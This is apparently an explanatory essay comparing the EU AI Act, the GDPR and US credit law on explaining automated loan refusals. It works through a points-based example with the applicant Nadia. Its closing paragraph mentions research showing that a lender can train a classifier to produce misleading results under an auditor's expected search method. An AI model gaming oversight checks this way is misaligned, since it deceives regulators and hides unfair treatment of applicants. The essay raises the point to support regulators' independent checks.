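The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters most when a human makes the final decision and the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions may not apply. According to a recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the right covers decisions based "mainly" on the system's output, which could include those of a loan officer who relies heavily on a score.

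A counterfactual covers only part of what Article 86 requires. An applicant who is told "earn €4,000 more" doesn't learn whether the loan officer could have overruled the score, or whether the officer had other reasons for refusing her.

It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). Shortly before that, the EU amended it through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The omnibus didn't change Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, so formally the article has applied since August 2026.

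But a bank has two arguments that it owes applicants nothing under Article 86 for now. The first is that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The second comes from the amended Article 111. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before Chapter III's start date, the Act applies to its operators only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces the Act's definition of "operator", which includes firms that use a system.

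Taken literally, the second argument would exempt every private lender's current classifier until a major redesign after December 2027. An applicant could reply that legislators postponed three sections and deliberately did not postpone her right. The bank's argument seems stronger, because the exemption covers the whole Act apart from its prohibitions. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

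### Specific reasons in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. Regulation B, which implements it, requires these to be the principal reasons. The lender can include them in its refusal notice or tell the applicant that she may request them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score.

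The official commentary on Regulation B says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It also says that a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied these rules to AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (CFPB, 2022) said that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders may not choose reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if those don't accurately describe the real ones.

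The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The withdrawal removed the agency's interpretation but not the duty, which comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The CFPB (2026) amended Regulation B in April, but the changes concern unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes, not the reasons in refusal notices.

### Why a reason is different from a counterfactual

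Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and approves anyone with at least 80. Nadia has 76. The commentary allows the lender to find the principal reasons for denying her by comparing her points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Nadia's points | Average among people who just passed | Difference | What would earn her another point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
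| Length of credit history | 12 | 20 | −8 | Another six months |
| Time in current job | 12 | 18 | −6 | Another six months |
| Income | 30 | 23 | +7 | 1,000 more a year |
| Use of card limit | 22 | 20 | +2 | Using 5 percentage points less |
| Total | 76 | 81 | −5 | |

The principal reasons for her refusal are the length of her credit history and her time in her current job. But she needs only 4 more points, and a counterfactual search might find that the easiest way to get them is to earn 4,000 more a year. Her counterfactual would then be a change in income, even though income is her strongest factor compared with people who passed. The lender's notice would be wrong if it gave income as the reason for refusal.

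She can't tell from the two correct reasons how close she was to approval, because someone with only 50 points could receive the same two. Nor can she tell that she could reach 80 by staying in her job for another year, which would earn her 2 points for credit history and 2 for employment.

The income counterfactual is also incomplete, because it doesn't show that Nadia could lose up to 12 points by changing jobs to earn more.

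### One refusal under both regimes

Suppose Nadia's lender operates in both the EU and the US and makes the decision without human involvement. It could send her one of three explanations:

| Explanation | GDPR request | US statement of reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Local: "You would have passed with 4,000 more income" | Close to what the Court suggests, but doesn't show which other data the lender used | Fails, because income isn't a principal reason |
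| Group-wise: "People with short credit histories should wait three years" | Relevant to her, but overstates the change she needs | Incomplete, because it leaves out her time in her job |
| Global: "Raise your income or use less of your card limit" | Doesn't explain how her data led to her result | Fails, because it names the two factors on which she did better than average |

The group-wise explanation would work for Nadia, since three more years in the same job would take her to 88 points. But the Court refers to the extent of the variation that would have changed the result, and she needs only one year. An explanation that gave the group a shared direction and each person their own amount would fit the judgment better than one that gave everyone the same fixed action.

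Using group-wise explanations as US notices is also risky when a method groups people by the change they need. Two applicants may both need 4,000 more in income, although one has a short credit history and the other has missed payments. Their principal reasons differ even though their counterfactuals are the same. A lender could instead group people by their reasons, if it checked each person's reasons.

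The lender could probably satisfy both regimes with one letter to the applicant. It would list the four factors, name credit history and time in her job as the principal reasons, and state that she was 4 points short. It would add that she could have passed with 4,000 more in income or another year in the same job. Neither regime requires the lender to approve her if she later makes either change.

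Global explanations are more useful before the decision. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require firms to provide meaningful information about the logic of their automated decisions without being asked, usually around the time they obtain someone's data. The lender may not have made a decision by then, so it can give every applicant the same description of the factors it uses. The Court reads these duties together with the right of access, but Nadia can still ask after the decision how the lender applied that logic to her.

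### Duties that need evidence about everyone

An accurate letter to Nadia doesn't show whether the classifier treats women worse than men. To find out, the lender needs evidence about many applicants, such as approval rates, error rates and recourse gaps. The laws discussed here don't require this evidence to come from global or group-wise counterfactuals, and averages of local ones could also serve.

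**Risk assessment.** Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment when a firm evaluates people extensively by automated means and makes significant decisions on that basis. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require lenders to assess how a high-risk credit system could affect fundamental rights, and which groups it is likely to affect, before they first use it.

**Discrimination testing in the EU.** Another of the postponed rules will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. The omnibus also added Article 4a, which lets firms use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. They may do this only when other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough, and they must delete the sensitive data afterward. Article 4a allows a bank that only uses a high-risk system to use sensitive data in this way but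 doesn't require it to test for bias, as the Future of Privacy Forum also points out.

**Discrimination testing in the US.** According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the April 2026 federal rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B and states that ECOA doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability. Disparate-impact liability covers practices that disadvantage a protected group, even without any intent to discriminate. On the CFPB's reading, a lender wouldn't violate ECOA merely because rejected women had to make larger changes than rejected men. The gap could still support a claim that the lender intentionally treated women differently.

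The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, but Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) cautions that courts may not accept the agency's interpretation. The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule severely weakens the agency's fair-lending enforcement. The rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under that Act in 2015, so a mortgage lender still has a legal reason to look for unequal effects.

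Article 58 of the GDPR lets data protection authorities obtain all the personal data and other information they need for their work. The amended Article 77 of the AI Act gives equality bodies and similar authorities a narrower power. They can ask the market surveillance authority for documents created or kept under the Act, and that authority can get them from the developer or the bank.

The broader power is more useful for checking recourse. If a bank provides only its own global summary, the regulator has to trust the method that produced it. Slack and colleagues showed that a lender can train a classifier to produce misleading results under a search method the lender expects. With access to the classifier and the applicants' records, the regulator can choose a different search method and compare the groups itself.
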